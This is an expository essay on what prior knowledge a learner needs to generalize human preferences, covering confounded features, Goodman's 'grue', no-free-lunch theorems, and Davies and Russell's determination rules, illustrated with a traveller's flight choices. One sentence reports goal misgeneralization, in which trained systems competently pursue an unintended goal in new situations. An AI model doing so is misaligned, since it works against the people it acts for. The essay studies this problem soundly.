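# What a Learner Must Already Know to Generalize Human Preferences Correctly

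## The problem of generalizing from a few choices

Preference learning means working out what someone wants from what they do, usually from what they choose, and then using the result to predict further choices or make them on the person's behalf. Economists do this with purchase records, streaming services do it with clicks, and AI researchers do it to give a system a goal that nobody has managed to write down. The observed choices are always few compared with the choices that could come up, so the learner, whether a person or a program, has to generalize from cases it has seen to cases it has not. Philosophers call this induction, and they have known since David Hume in the eighteenth century that logic alone does not justify it.

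### Ana's flights

A traveller called Ana has chosen three times between a nonstop morning flight and a one-stop evening flight at the same price, and each time she took the nonstop morning flight. For her fourth trip, the options are a nonstop evening flight and a one-stop morning flight. Which does she want?

A feature is a property that can differ between options. The flights in this example have two features, the number of stops and the time of departure. Each recorded choice is a demonstration, an observed choice or course of action from which someone hopes to infer a preference. A hypothesis is a possible account of what Ana wants that is specific enough to predict choices she has not yet made. "Ana wants to avoid stops" is a hypothesis, and so is "Ana wants to travel in the morning". Both fit all three demonstrations, but they predict different choices for the fourth trip. Every nonstop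 flight in the record left in the morning, and every one-stop flight left in the evening. Features that always occur together in the data are confounded, and a learner cannot tell from such data alone which feature mattered.

A reward function represents what someone wants by giving each state or option a number. Suppose Ana's reward function gives a flight *a* points for being nonstop and *b* points for leaving in the morning, and adds them up. The nonstop morning flight then scores *a* + *b* and the one-stop evening flight scores 0. If she always takes the flight with the higher score, which is a strong assumption, we can infer from her three choices that *a* + *b* is greater than zero. Her fourth choice depends on whether *a* is greater than *b*, which we can't infer from the first three.

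| What Ana wants | *a* | *b* | Score of the flight she took three times | Her fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few stops; time is irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 1 | Nonstop evening |
| Mornings; stops are irrelevant | 0 | 1 | 1 | One-stop morning |
| Both, but mornings more | 1 | 2 | 3 | One-stop morning |
| Few stops; she rather dislikes mornings | 3 | −1 | 2 | Nonstop evening |

A hundred more choices between the same two kinds of flight would leave every row of this table standing.

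Probability alone does not solve the problem either. A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data. Bayes' rule revises them by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a learner starts with 50% on "Ana avoids stops", 30% on "Ana wants mornings" and 20% on "Ana wants evenings". Her three choices would have been impossible if she wanted evenings, so that hypothesis drops to zero, and the other two rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. But the odds between stops and mornings remain five to three, because her choices were equally likely under both hypotheses. Occasional slips on Ana's part would not change this, as long as they were also equally likely under both.

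### Why more data of any kind leaves a gap

Ana's confound is an ordinary one that comes from an unlucky schedule, and observing her fourth choice just once would remove it. But the argument that data alone never justify a generalization is meant to show that some gap of this kind remains whatever the schedule.

1. For any finite record of choices, several hypotheses agree with the whole record and disagree about some choice outside it.
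2. The record can count against a hypothesis only by containing choices that the hypothesis excludes or makes less likely.
3. So the record gives no reason to prefer one of the hypotheses that fit it equally well.
4. A learner that predicts a particular choice anyway must therefore be relying on something besides the record.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known support for the claim that rival hypotheses always exist in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), using an invented colour word, "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines it, a thing is grue if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. This record supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two hypotheses predict different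 colours for the first emerald dug up after *t*. Green and grue are confounded features, and by definition no observation before *t* can distinguish them. Similarly, Ana may want nonstop flights until New Year and one-stop flights from then on.

Forbidding hypotheses that mention dates would not rule out this silly one, Goodman argued, because whether a predicate mentions a date depends on which words are basic. Let "bleen" cover things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. In English, "grue" needs a date in its definition and "green" does not. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" needs the date, because a thing is green if it is grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not so examined. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of form or grammar can separate the respectable predicates from the silly ones. Goodman's own solution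 was what he called entrenchment. People favour "green" because they have used it in many earlier predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". This describes how people choose their predicates, and Goodman thought that nobody could ask for more. It does little to help the designer of a program, which has no history of earlier predictions unless someone supplies one.

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a machine learner without an inductive bias can only repeat its training examples. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the data equally well. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, treats Goodman's puzzle and Mitchell's bias as two views of the same requirement, that a learner must bring prior knowledge to its examples to tell a sound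 generalization from a bad one.

We can see why Mitchell's point holds by counting hypotheses. Two features with two values each make four kinds of flight, which form six possible pairs. If a hypothesis can specify either flight as the winner of each pair, there are 2⁶ = 64 hypotheses. Ana's three choices all concern the same pair, so they eliminate only 32. Of the 32 that remain, 16 predict that she will take the nonstop evening flight on the fourth trip and 16 predict the one-stop morning flight. They also split evenly on every other pair she has not yet faced. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general case by the same count. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* inputs already observed, *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the observations, and for any new input, exactly one in *k* of them gives each possible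 output. A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities on all the functions will therefore still assign equal probabilities to every possible output for a new input, after any amount of data.

A learner with a modest bias might assume that Ana ranks the four kinds of flight from best to worst and sticks to her ranking. That leaves only 24 hypotheses, and her choices cut them to 12. Eight of the 12 put the nonstop morning flight above the nonstop evening flight, so a learner that weighs the rankings equally would give two-to-one odds that Ana prefers the morning flight, even though it has never seen her choose between the two. But assuming consistency doesn't help the learner make the prediction it needs, because the 12 rankings split six to six on the fourth trip.

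### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gave the argument its most famous mathematical form. It showed that for any two learning algorithms, loosely speaking, each does better than the other on equally many targets. A target, or target function, is the true rule that gives the correct output for every possible input. For Ana, it would be a list of what she would pick from every pair. People now call results of this type no-free-lunch theorems.

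The theorem concerns error on inputs outside the training data, averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight on each. It holds for measures of error such as counting wrong answers. Under these conditions, every algorithm that answers yes-or-no questions has an expected error of exactly one half, the same as a coin toss.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with someone who tries to predict each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the previous days' results. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method is right every day in one history, wrong every day in another, makes one mistake in three histories, and makes two in the remaining three. "Expect more of the same" therefore has the same distribution of mistakes as "expect the opposite".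 Wolpert's own example compares two ways of choosing among prediction methods. Cross-validation, a routine tool of machine learning, tests each method on data held back from training and keeps the one that did best, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that did worst. Averaged over all targets, they perform equally well.

Experience can sharpen a bias, and a later stage of learning can inherit it, but the first bias has to come from somewhere other than experience. Suppose a booking program has already served thousands of travellers and has learned from them what people like Ana tend to want. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the program still needs a bias to generalize from those travellers to the next one. If each earlier traveller's full set of preferences counts as one observation, then the next traveller is just another new input, and the same count applies: every possible set of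 preferences for her remains open, and equally many of the functions that fit the earlier observations predict each one. They make the same point about evolution with a toy population of creatures, each of which computes some fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. If the first generation was a uniform sample of all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, despite their perfect record.

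### The world is not a uniform draw

Most readers will probably still trust cross-validation, because the theorem gives equal weight to every possible target, and nobody believes that the world is like that. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that even if people have seen a blue sky for a thousand years, equal weights on all possible sequences of colours would make green as likely as blue tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that assuming a uniform distribution means assuming that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that no algorithm learns under this assumption. They add that Wolpert should have justified the assumption and never did.

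Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained neural networks to measure how far the labels in ordinary datasets can be compressed. The labels shrank a great deal, which almost never happens with uniformly random labels, so the researchers could reject with extremely high confidence the idea that they were random in this way. They then rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks generalized well, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models with random, untrained weights also favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones. If real-world data tend to follow simple patterns and networks favour such patterns, one general-purpose learner can do well on many problems.

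This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem makes machine learning hopeless, but it does not show that data suffice. On the reply's own account, a learner succeeds because its bias matches the structure of the world, and that match is an assumption about the world, though one that is well supported for many datasets. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that the uniform distribution was a tool for proving things and not a description of reality, and points out that non-uniformity alone is no reason to prefer one algorithm over another. One has to say how the world departs from uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree with Wolpert but keep a weaker theorem that requires no averaging: for any method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well.

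A preference for simplicity doesn't settle Ana's case on its own. "Only stops matter" and "only the time matters" each mention one feature, so they seem equally simple. A learner could break the tie by counting symbols, but then the answer depends on its vocabulary. In a booking database with a column for morning departures and none for stops, the morning hypothesis is shorter to write down. If the database has a column for stops instead, the stops hypothesis is shorter. Goodman described the same kind of dependence on vocabulary. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some suitable code. They propose measuring length relative to all the information the learner already has, which shifts the question to what the learner knows at the start. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, make a related complaint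 about current explanations of deep learning. Classical theory has theorems that tie a small class of candidate models to a small gap between performance on old and new data. No such theorem covers the newer appeals to the simplicity of an individual model, and they argue that the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption in these appeals.

Some assumption about the world is therefore unavoidable, but it need not be a sweeping one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that Hume had confused the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the claim that there is one assumption every induction needs. Only the first claim is plausible. On this view, the learner can book Ana's flight without first showing that nature is uniform. It needs a much more local premise, about Ana or about travellers, that treats stops and mornings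 differently and is true of her. This premise might be a determination, a relation in which cases that agree on one set of features must also agree on an outcome. It might also be an expectation drawn from other people's choices, in the spirit of Goodman's example of bags that each hold marbles of a single colour.

Ana's record cannot confirm a local premise, because a learner with the opposite premise would have predicted her first three choices equally well. To tell the two premises apart, the learner needs a distinguishing case, a situation in which two candidate preferences call for different behaviour. It may not meet one until it is already buying the ticket. Researchers have seen trained systems fail this way, competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations even though all their feedback was correct. They call this failure goal misgeneralization. Which assumptions justify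 inferring a preference from a few choices, and how would anyone know that they hold?

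## Determination rules and why one example can be enough

The local premise that would settle Ana's fourth trip has a logical form that Davies and Russell (1987) worked out in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* for a learner with only one example. They studied analogy, in which someone concludes that a new case has some property because it resembles an old case that has it. They call the old case the source and the new case the target. For Ana, the source is one of her recorded choices, and the target is the choice she is about to make.

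### Two Mustangs

Bob and John each own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too. If John's car is red, Bob's could still be any colour. The two arguments have the same form:

1. The source has properties *P* and *Q*.
2. The target has property *P*.
3. So the target has property *Q*.

Both arguments have true premises, yet the one about value is good and the one about colour is worthless. The difference must lie in something the premises leave out. What Davies and Russell call the justification problem is to find background knowledge that, added to the premises, makes the conclusion follow.

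The conclusion about Bob's car would certainly follow if we knew that all 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchbacks are worth about $3,500. But anyone who knew this could price Bob's car without hearing about John's, so the example would be unnecessary. Davies and Russell therefore add the non-redundancy problem, which requires that the background knowledge not imply the conclusion from facts about the target alone. They thought that much of the machine learning of their day failed this requirement. The robot Shakey "learned" sequences of actions for reaching its goals, but its planning program and its list of possible actions already implied all of them. Storing the sequences saved time later but added no knowledge in the logician's sense.

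Many AI researchers hoped to rely on similarity instead. Davies describes a program by Patrick Winston that counted the attributes two cases had in common and, if the count was high enough, transferred a further attribute from one to the other. The Mustangs are a counterexample to this approach. The two cars are equally similar whether the question is about colour or value, so no similarity measure that ignores what is being inferred can support one conclusion but not the other. A similarity count does use John's car, so the example isn't redundant, but the count doesn't justify the conclusion because it supplies no knowledge that would make the conclusion follow.

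The usual tests for generalizing from many examples don't help either. One car gives us no run of confirming cases and no counterexample to either conclusion, and "red" is as entrenched, in Goodman's sense, as any word for a price.

Similarity is even less useful with Ana's record. The nonstop evening flight and the one-stop morning flight each share one feature with the flight she took three times, so counting shared features produces a tie.

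### What determination is

Bob may not know what his car is worth but still know that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value. This kind of knowledge is called a determination, and it solves both problems. If John's car matches Bob's on all six, the determination and the price of John's car together imply the price of Bob's. The determination alone doesn't imply any price, so the example is still needed. We can't infer the colour of Bob's car from John's in the same way, because nobody believes that these six facts determine colour.

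Davies and Russell define determination in three forms. The simplest is a disjunction, in which ∀*x* means "for every *x*" and → means "implies":

∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → *Q*(*x*)) or ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → not *Q*(*x*))

A learner may start by assuming that either everything with property *P* has property *Q* or nothing with *P* does. Davies gives the example of a driver who assumes that either all cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge pay a toll or none of them do. Seeing one car pay rules out the second possibility, so the driver can get the money ready. The assumption covers only cars leaving by that bridge, so the driver learns nothing about other bridges.

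Most of what people know in this line concerns quantities or categories with many possible values, such as prices. For these there is the functional form, which Davies and Russell took from the theory of databases:

∀*x*, *y*: *F*(*x*) = *F*(*y*) → *G*(*x*) = *G*(*y*)

Under a determination rule, any two cases with the same value of *F* also have the same value of *G*. *F* can stand for several features at once, as it does for the cars. Someone can know that the rule holds without knowing which value of *G* goes with any particular value of *F*.

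The general definition covers both of these and more. It relates two schemata, which are sentences with gaps in them, such as "*x* has nationality *n*" and "*x* has native language *l*". Call the left-hand schema *D* and the right-hand one *R*. The variable *x*, which picks out the case, occurs in both. The predictor *y* occurs only in *D* and the response *z* only in *R*. Then *D* determines *R* if and only if:

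for all *y* and *z*: if some *x* satisfies both *D*[*x*, *y*] and *R*[*x*, *z*], then every *x* that satisfies *D*[*x*, *y*] also satisfies *R*[*x*, *z*]

In other words, a single case in which *y* goes with *z* guarantees that *y* goes with *z* everywhere. A gap can also stand for "whether or not", so either side of a rule can include yes-or-no facts. One of Davies and Russell's examples is that, for student athletes, the school, the year, the sport and whether the athlete is female together determine who the coach is and whether the athlete has to do sit-ups. The condition "for student athletes" is part of the left-hand schema and limits the rule to the cases where its author believes it.

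Determination is easily confused with three better-known relations, one of which is implication. If *P* implies *Q*, then *P* also determines *Q*, but *P* can determine *Q* without implying it. Implication is the special case in which the learner already knows the answer, so examples are redundant.

Determination, unlike correlation, isn't symmetrical. An American's zip code determines which state the person lives in, but the state doesn't determine the zip code. Determination can also hold when the ordinary correlation coefficient is zero. If *y* is the square of *x* and the values of *x* lie evenly around zero, *x* determines *y* completely, but a straight-line fit wouldn't show it. Davies makes a related point about regression. The "coefficient of determination" measures how well a particular equation predicts the outcome, so a low value may mean only that the equation was the wrong one.

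A determinant also doesn't have to be a cause. A zip code doesn't cause anyone to live in Ohio, and Davies and Russell note that symptoms determine a disease, although less well than the disease determines the symptoms. People often believe in a determination because they have a causal theory, such as that the tax office decides who gets a refund, but an analogy can be good without one. Paul Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. Points were known to attract the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and Franklin had listed twelve other properties that the fluid shared with lightning. He knew of no cause connecting those twelve properties with attraction to points.

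### Finding the right source

Davies and Russell turned the definition into a procedure for a logic program. To answer a question, the program can look up the answer, derive it from an ordinary if-then rule, or infer it by analogy using a determination rule. Suppose the question is "What is Jack's native language?" and the database holds the following facts.

| | Nationality | Sex | Height | Native language |
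|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | UK | Male | 6′ | Unknown |
| Giuseppe | Italy | Male | 6′ | Italian |
| Jill | UK | Female | 5′10″ | English |

The program also has the rule that nationality determines native language, except for the Swiss. It then takes five steps:

1. It finds a determination rule with the question on its right-hand side. Here this is the rule about nationality.
2. It looks up the target's values for the left-hand side. Jack is British, and so not Swiss.
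3. It searches for another person with the same values, and finds Jill.
4. It reads the answer off the source. Jill's native language is English.
5. It returns "English" as the answer for Jack.

Giuseppe matches Jack on two of the three facts and Jill matches him on only one, so a program that counted similarities would conclude that Jack speaks Italian. The procedure never compares heights. It can also use a match that the database doesn't contain explicitly. If Jill's entry gave only her birthplace, London, a further rule connecting birthplace with nationality would be enough to make her a source.

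The order of the steps saves work because the program has identified which facts to match before it starts looking for a match. Davies and Russell contrast this with a database of 7,500 car models that has a separate if-then rule for each model's price. A program working backwards from the question would try half of these rules on average before reaching the right one. With one determination rule and a typical car of each model, the program needs four steps.

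### One choice of Ana's

To apply the functional form to Ana, let *x* be any choice she makes between two flights, labeled A and B, that cost the same but differ in the number of stops. Let *F*(*x*) be the letter of the flight with fewer stops and *G*(*x*) the letter of the flight she takes. The premise is that for any two such choices *x* and *y*, if *F*(*x*) = *F*(*y*), then *G*(*x*) = *G*(*y*).

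On her first trip, A was the nonstop morning flight, so *F* was A. She took that flight, so *G* was also A. On the fourth trip, let A be the nonstop evening flight. *F* is A again, so *G* must be A, and the learner should book that flight. The learner can infer this from her first choice alone, so her second and third choices add nothing.

This works only if the letters are used consistently. If A meant the flight on the left of the screen, and the nonstop flight had moved to the right for the fourth trip, *F* would have a value that never occurred in the record. The learner could then get no answer from the premise without also assuming that screen position makes no difference to Ana. The simplest way to build in that assumption is to call the flight with fewer stops A every time. The premise then means that Ana either always takes the flight with fewer stops or never does.

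The learner can't infer from this premise alone that she dislikes stops, because it would be equally true of a traveller who likes spending a few hours in an unfamiliar airport and always takes a one-stop flight when there is one. Her first choice shows the learner which kind of traveller she is.

The scores from the first section, *a* points for a nonstop flight and *b* for a morning one, show exactly what the premise and her first choice each contribute. When only one of two flights is nonstop, its lead is *a* + *b*, *a* or *a* − *b*, depending on which of them leaves in the morning. The premise that stops determine her choice means that these three numbers have the same sign, which is true exactly when |*a*| > |*b*|. This leaves open whether *a* is positive or negative. Her first choice shows that *a* + *b* > 0. Together, but not separately, the two facts imply that *a* is positive and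 greater than *b*.

The premise leaves only eight of the 64 ways to name a winner for each of the six pairs of flights. The four pairs that differ in stops must all favor the same number of stops, which allows two possibilities, and each of these allows four combinations of winners for the two pairs with equal stops. One observed choice cuts the eight to four, all of which predict the nonstop evening flight. These four still split evenly on whether she would prefer a nonstop flight in the morning or in the evening, because the premise doesn't constrain choices between flights with the same number of stops.

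A learner that started from the premise that departure time determines Ana's choice would reason the same way. It would assume |*b*| > |*a*|, infer from her first choice that *b* is positive, and book the one-stop morning flight with equal confidence. Both inferences are valid, so which flight is right depends on which premise is true of Ana, and critics of the account have focused on this point.

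### Certainty, exceptions and ignorance

If a determination rule and one example together entail the conclusion, no inductive leap seems to remain. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, object that this makes analogy purely deductive, whereas new information can overturn real analogies. They keep the rule as a premise but give it a probability. A learner that is 80% sure of the rule should then be at least 80% sure of the conclusion, which could be true even if the rule is false. They illustrate this with two Swedish students at Australian universities, Bjorn and Anna. Someone who hears Bjorn speak fluent English should become more confident that Anna does too, to the extent that nationality and level of study determine which languages people speak. If someone argues that a tiger must be kind because it has a tail like the family cat's, the argument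 relies on the rule that tails determine temperament. That rule is implausible, so the argument gives little reason to believe the tiger is kind.

This amendment is sensible and takes little away from the original account. Putting the inference in deductive form moved all of its risk into one premise, where people can examine it, but did not remove that risk.

Strict rules also have exceptions. Davies and Russell excluded the Swiss by adding "and is not Swiss" to the left-hand side of the rule about languages, which works if the programmer has thought of the exception. Davies soon added India and Canada as exceptions, and Walliser and colleagues mention immigrants who have changed their nationality. A complete list of exceptions would be very long. Davies concedes that nobody can state exceptionless rules for complicated outcomes. He says this has led researchers to treat such rules as defaults,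 which hold unless there is reason to think otherwise, or to replace them with partial, statistical relations. His own replacement is uniformity, the graded counterpart of determination.

Ana's rule has exceptions too. All her recorded flights cost the same, and she might well accept a stop to save $400. A programmer can restrict the rule to flights at equal prices, but only after noticing that price might matter, and the harmful exceptions are the ones that never occur during training.

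The hardest objection is that people seldom know any rule of this kind. Bartha's encyclopedia entry gives an example from 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on humans showed that it did. Nobody at the time could have listed the properties that determine whether a drug relieves pain. Researchers test drugs on animals because they don't know all the relevant factors. Bartha concludes that stating and supporting a determination rule is at least as difficult as justifying the original analogy.

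This is logically correct. Given the facts about the source and the target, the rule entails the conclusion, so the rule cannot be more probable than the conclusion. But the rule need not be harder to support in practice, because evidence for it can come from cases that have no direct bearing on the target. For example, observing that Italians speak Italian and Danes speak Danish supports the rule that nationality determines language, even though it is no evidence about which language the British speak. The rule also requires much less knowledge than a full theory would. Davies and Russell observe that people know this rule even though no theory comes close to predicting a language's grammar and vocabulary from facts about the nation that speaks it.

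Walliser and colleagues sharpen the worry about the disjunctive form by asking how anyone could learn that either all gold objects resist acid or none do, without learning which. Any observation of gold consistent with the disjunction supports one half of it in particular, which makes the source redundant again. They answer by stating the rule for a whole family of properties. In Goodman's example, someone who has looked into many bags of marbles can come to believe that each bag holds a single colour before opening the next one. Walliser and colleagues say that Davies and Russell missed this difference. The criticism is fair to the disjunction taken alone, but it doesn't apply to the functional form or the general definition, which already cover every value of the predictor. For Ana, support for "either she always takes the flight with fewer stops or she never does" would have to come from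 something wider than her own choices about stops, such as how other travellers choose.

Bartha complains that the rules are mostly unknown. Walliser and colleagues reply that a rule can set the standard for an argument even when nobody knows whether the rule is true. An analogy is as strong as the degree of belief its rule deserves, and if no degree of belief is reasonable, that counts against the analogy. This is a good answer to the question of what would justify an inference, but it doesn't help someone who has to find the rule.

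### Norton's local facts

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton doubts that any general form separates good analogies from bad ones, and he traces the attempts to find one. The simplest schema, in which things that share one property share another, allows far too many bad analogies. Logicians added that the properties must be causally connected, but this was still too permissive. Physicists once inferred that light waves must travel through a medium, as sound and water waves do, and the analogy looked strong until Einstein's theory of relativity. Later philosophers, including Bartha, added further conditions for different types of analogy. Norton argues that the additions will never end because no universal schema exists. In his view, a particular fact about the things being compared, which he calls the fact of analogy, justifies an analogical inference,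 and we find out whether the inference is good by investigating that fact.

One of Norton's examples is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and merge with it. Mountain tops on earth light up in the same way at sunrise. For Norton, the fact of analogy is that the dark patterns on the moon are shadows made by straight rays of sunlight. Given this fact, simple geometry shows that the bright points are high ground and that the highest of them stand about four miles above the surface. Galileo's inductive risk was in accepting that the patterns were shadows.

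The "Reynolds analogy" in engineering is another example. Hot gas flowing through a tube loses momentum by friction with the wall, and it also loses heat to the wall. The analogy is the conjecture that the same mechanism carries both away, in which case *f*/8 = *St*, where *f* and *St* are standard measures of the friction and the heat transfer. Friction is easy to measure and heat transfer is difficult, so the equation would be very useful. Engineers tested it by taking measurements, not by consulting a theory of analogy, and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

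Norton's view is less opposed to Davies and Russell's than it looks. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, points out that some of Norton's facts, including the one behind the Reynolds analogy, can be read as determination rules. Davies and Russell never claimed that logic could supply such rules. In their account, too, a fact about cars licenses the inference about Bob's Mustang.

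Norton and Davies and Russell differ over whether the source of an analogy can be redundant. Once Galileo had accepted that the moon's dark patterns were shadows, he no longer needed the comparison with the earth. Norton agrees, saying that a head turning in a lantern-lit room, with the tip of the nose catching the light first, would have served equally well. The earth is redundant by Davies and Russell's standard, and Norton accepts that. Someone who wants to learn a preference from a choice cannot, because the choice is meant to supply what the background knowledge lacks. A local fact that licenses an inference about Ana is useful only if it leaves something for her choice to reveal.

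Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal schema. His main criticism is that Norton often reverses the order of reasoning, because the fact of analogy may be the conclusion rather than the starting point. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so it is reasonable to conjecture that the cube has the largest volume among boxes under a similar constraint. A general theorem covers both cases, but people make the conjecture before they have the theorem, and wouldn't need the analogy if they had it. In the nineteenth century, some physicists supposed that the spectral lines of hydrogen were like the notes of a tuning fork, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They were testing whether atoms behave like tuning forks, and had no independent evidence that they do. Bartha's own standard is weaker. He thinks an analogy is worth following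 up if the relevant features are clearly connected in the source, at least some of them have counterparts in the target, and none is known to be missing there.

Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, replies that his theory is about what makes an inference good, not how scientists arrive at it. A scientist may rely on a fact of analogy without being able to state it. If there is no such fact, the inference is a fallacy, however reasonable it looked at the time. Norton accepts that the physicists who reasoned from tuning forks to the lines of hydrogen had no warrant, because those lines have a quantum-mechanical origin.

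Norton's reply is consistent, but it means that people may be unable to tell whether their inference is warranted until long after they have made it. A learner that has to buy Ana's ticket can't wait that long. It could apply Bartha's standard in advance, but "she avoids stops" and "she wants mornings" would both meet it, as hypotheses that deserve a closer look. That is enough reason to ask her a question, but not to spend her money. People also need some way to know the local facts, and that knowledge presumably rests on earlier inductions. Norton hoped that his theory would neutralize Hume's problem, but in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Skeels (2020) separates two versions of the theory and argues that neither does.

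### Where the rules might come from

Davies and Russell admitted that they had a method for drawing correct conclusions from correct determination rules, and that how to acquire the rules was a new problem that their work had created. They listed four ways, which are given here with simple illustrations:

- **Deduce the rule from other known facts.** If an airline's published policy sets the baggage fee by fare class alone, it follows that fare class determines the fee.
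- **Induce it from instances.** The learner calculates how often cases that agree on the left-hand side also agree on the right.
- **Induce it from a collection of specific rules.** "Italians speak Italian" and "Danes speak Danish" suggest that nationality determines language.
- **Generalize from narrower determination rules.** If model and year determine the value of a Ford, and the same goes for a Toyota, they may do so for cars in general.

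They called the inductive routes "conceptually straightforward, if pragmatically troublesome". Experiments were under way with CYC, a large database of common-sense knowledge, and they were also building expert systems to learn such rules from examples in market forecasting and diagnosing mechanical faults from sound. They described the early results as very promising.

Calculating from instances does not resolve the confound in Ana's case. In her three recorded choices, the number of stops determines which flight she takes without exception, and so does the time of departure. Only new choices by Ana, or choices by other people, could separate the two rules.

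## Relevance and the number of examples needed

Adding variables to the left-hand side of a true determination rule never makes it false. If the number of stops determines which flight Ana takes, then so do the number of stops and the colour of her coat together. Davies gives a more extreme case, in which the colour of someone's shirt determines how many steps the Statue of Liberty has. The number of steps doesn't change, so it is the same on any two days when the shirt is the same colour, which is all the definition requires.

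Superfluous features never make a sound inference unsound. They do matter to a learner that has to decide what to look at, because each one is another respect in which an old case has to match the new one. Davies therefore defined relevance. A feature *F* is relevant to an outcome *G* if there is some set of features *D* such that:

1. *F* belongs to *D*;
2. *D* determines *G*;
3. *D* without *F* does not determine *G*.

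The shirt fails the third condition because any set that determines the number of steps still does so after we remove the shirt, even if the shirt was its only member. Similarly, a person's zip code and the niceness of the neighbours together determine which state the person lives in, but the zip code alone is enough.

A predicate like Goodman's "grue" can make the colour of Ana's coat count as relevant to whether she takes a flight. Suppose a flight "matches" if her coat is red and she takes the flight, or if her coat isn't red and she doesn't take it. Her coat's colour and whether the flight matches together determine whether she takes it, but matching alone doesn't, so the colour counts as relevant. To avoid this, someone has to decide in advance which features may go into *D*.

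Davies also gave relevance a graded form, based on uniformity. The uniformity of *G* given *F* is the probability that two cases with the same value of *F* also have the same *G*, averaged over the values of *F*. Averaging over values instead of individual cases can make a large difference. In Davies's example, someone on a desert island sees one green bird of an unknown species and wonders whether the next will be green too. Suppose the castaway knows ten other species. Nine have a single colour each, and in the tenth, two birds match only 20% of the time. The average over species is 92%. But if the tenth species makes up 90% of all birds, nearly all same-species pairs belong to it, so same-species pairs overall match only about 20% of the time. The 92% figure is the better guide because the castaway is looking at a new species.

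The statistical relevance of *F* to *G* is the change that knowing *F* makes:

*R*(*F*, *G*) = | *U*(*G* | *F*) − Pr(*G*(*x*) = *G*(*y*)) |

*U* is the uniformity, and the other term is the probability that two cases picked at random have the same *G*.

### A window by day, an aisle by night

Suppose Ana wants a window seat by day and an aisle seat by night. A booking program offers her one seat at a time, and she accepts or refuses it. If the four combinations of seat and time are equally common, she accepts half of the window seats and half of the aisle seats, so knowing only the seat doesn't help predict her answer. Two offers picked at random get the same answer with probability 1/2, and the probability is still 1/2 if both offers are for the same kind of seat. The seat therefore has zero statistical relevance, and so does the time of day.

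Yet the seat is relevant by the logical definition, because seat and time together determine her answer and time alone does not. The logical definition is clearly right here, since Ana would be annoyed to get the wrong seat. The statistic also changes with her schedule, even if her preferences stay the same. If 80% of her flights are during the day, two offers of the same kind of seat get the same answer with probability 0.68, and the relevance of the seat rises from zero to 0.18.

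A program that scored features one at a time and kept the high scorers would discard both features under the even schedule. It could instead score each feature by how much uniformity it adds to the others. Seat and time together have a uniformity of 1 and time alone has 1/2, so seat adds 1/2. But the program would then have to examine sets of features, and there are many more sets than features.

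Learning theorists often use a simpler test. In *Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^o(k)*, a variable is relevant if two cases that differ only in that variable have different outcomes. Swapping a window seat for an aisle seat on a day flight changes Ana's answer, so the seat is relevant. This test agrees with Davies's definition whenever every combination of features can occur, but not when features are confounded. In Ana's original record, stops and departure time each determine on their own which flights she took, so both are relevant under Davies's definition. Neither is relevant under the simpler test, because no two of the flights differ in only one of these features. Learning which feature matters to her would require applying either definition to all the flights she might encounter, most of which are not in the record.

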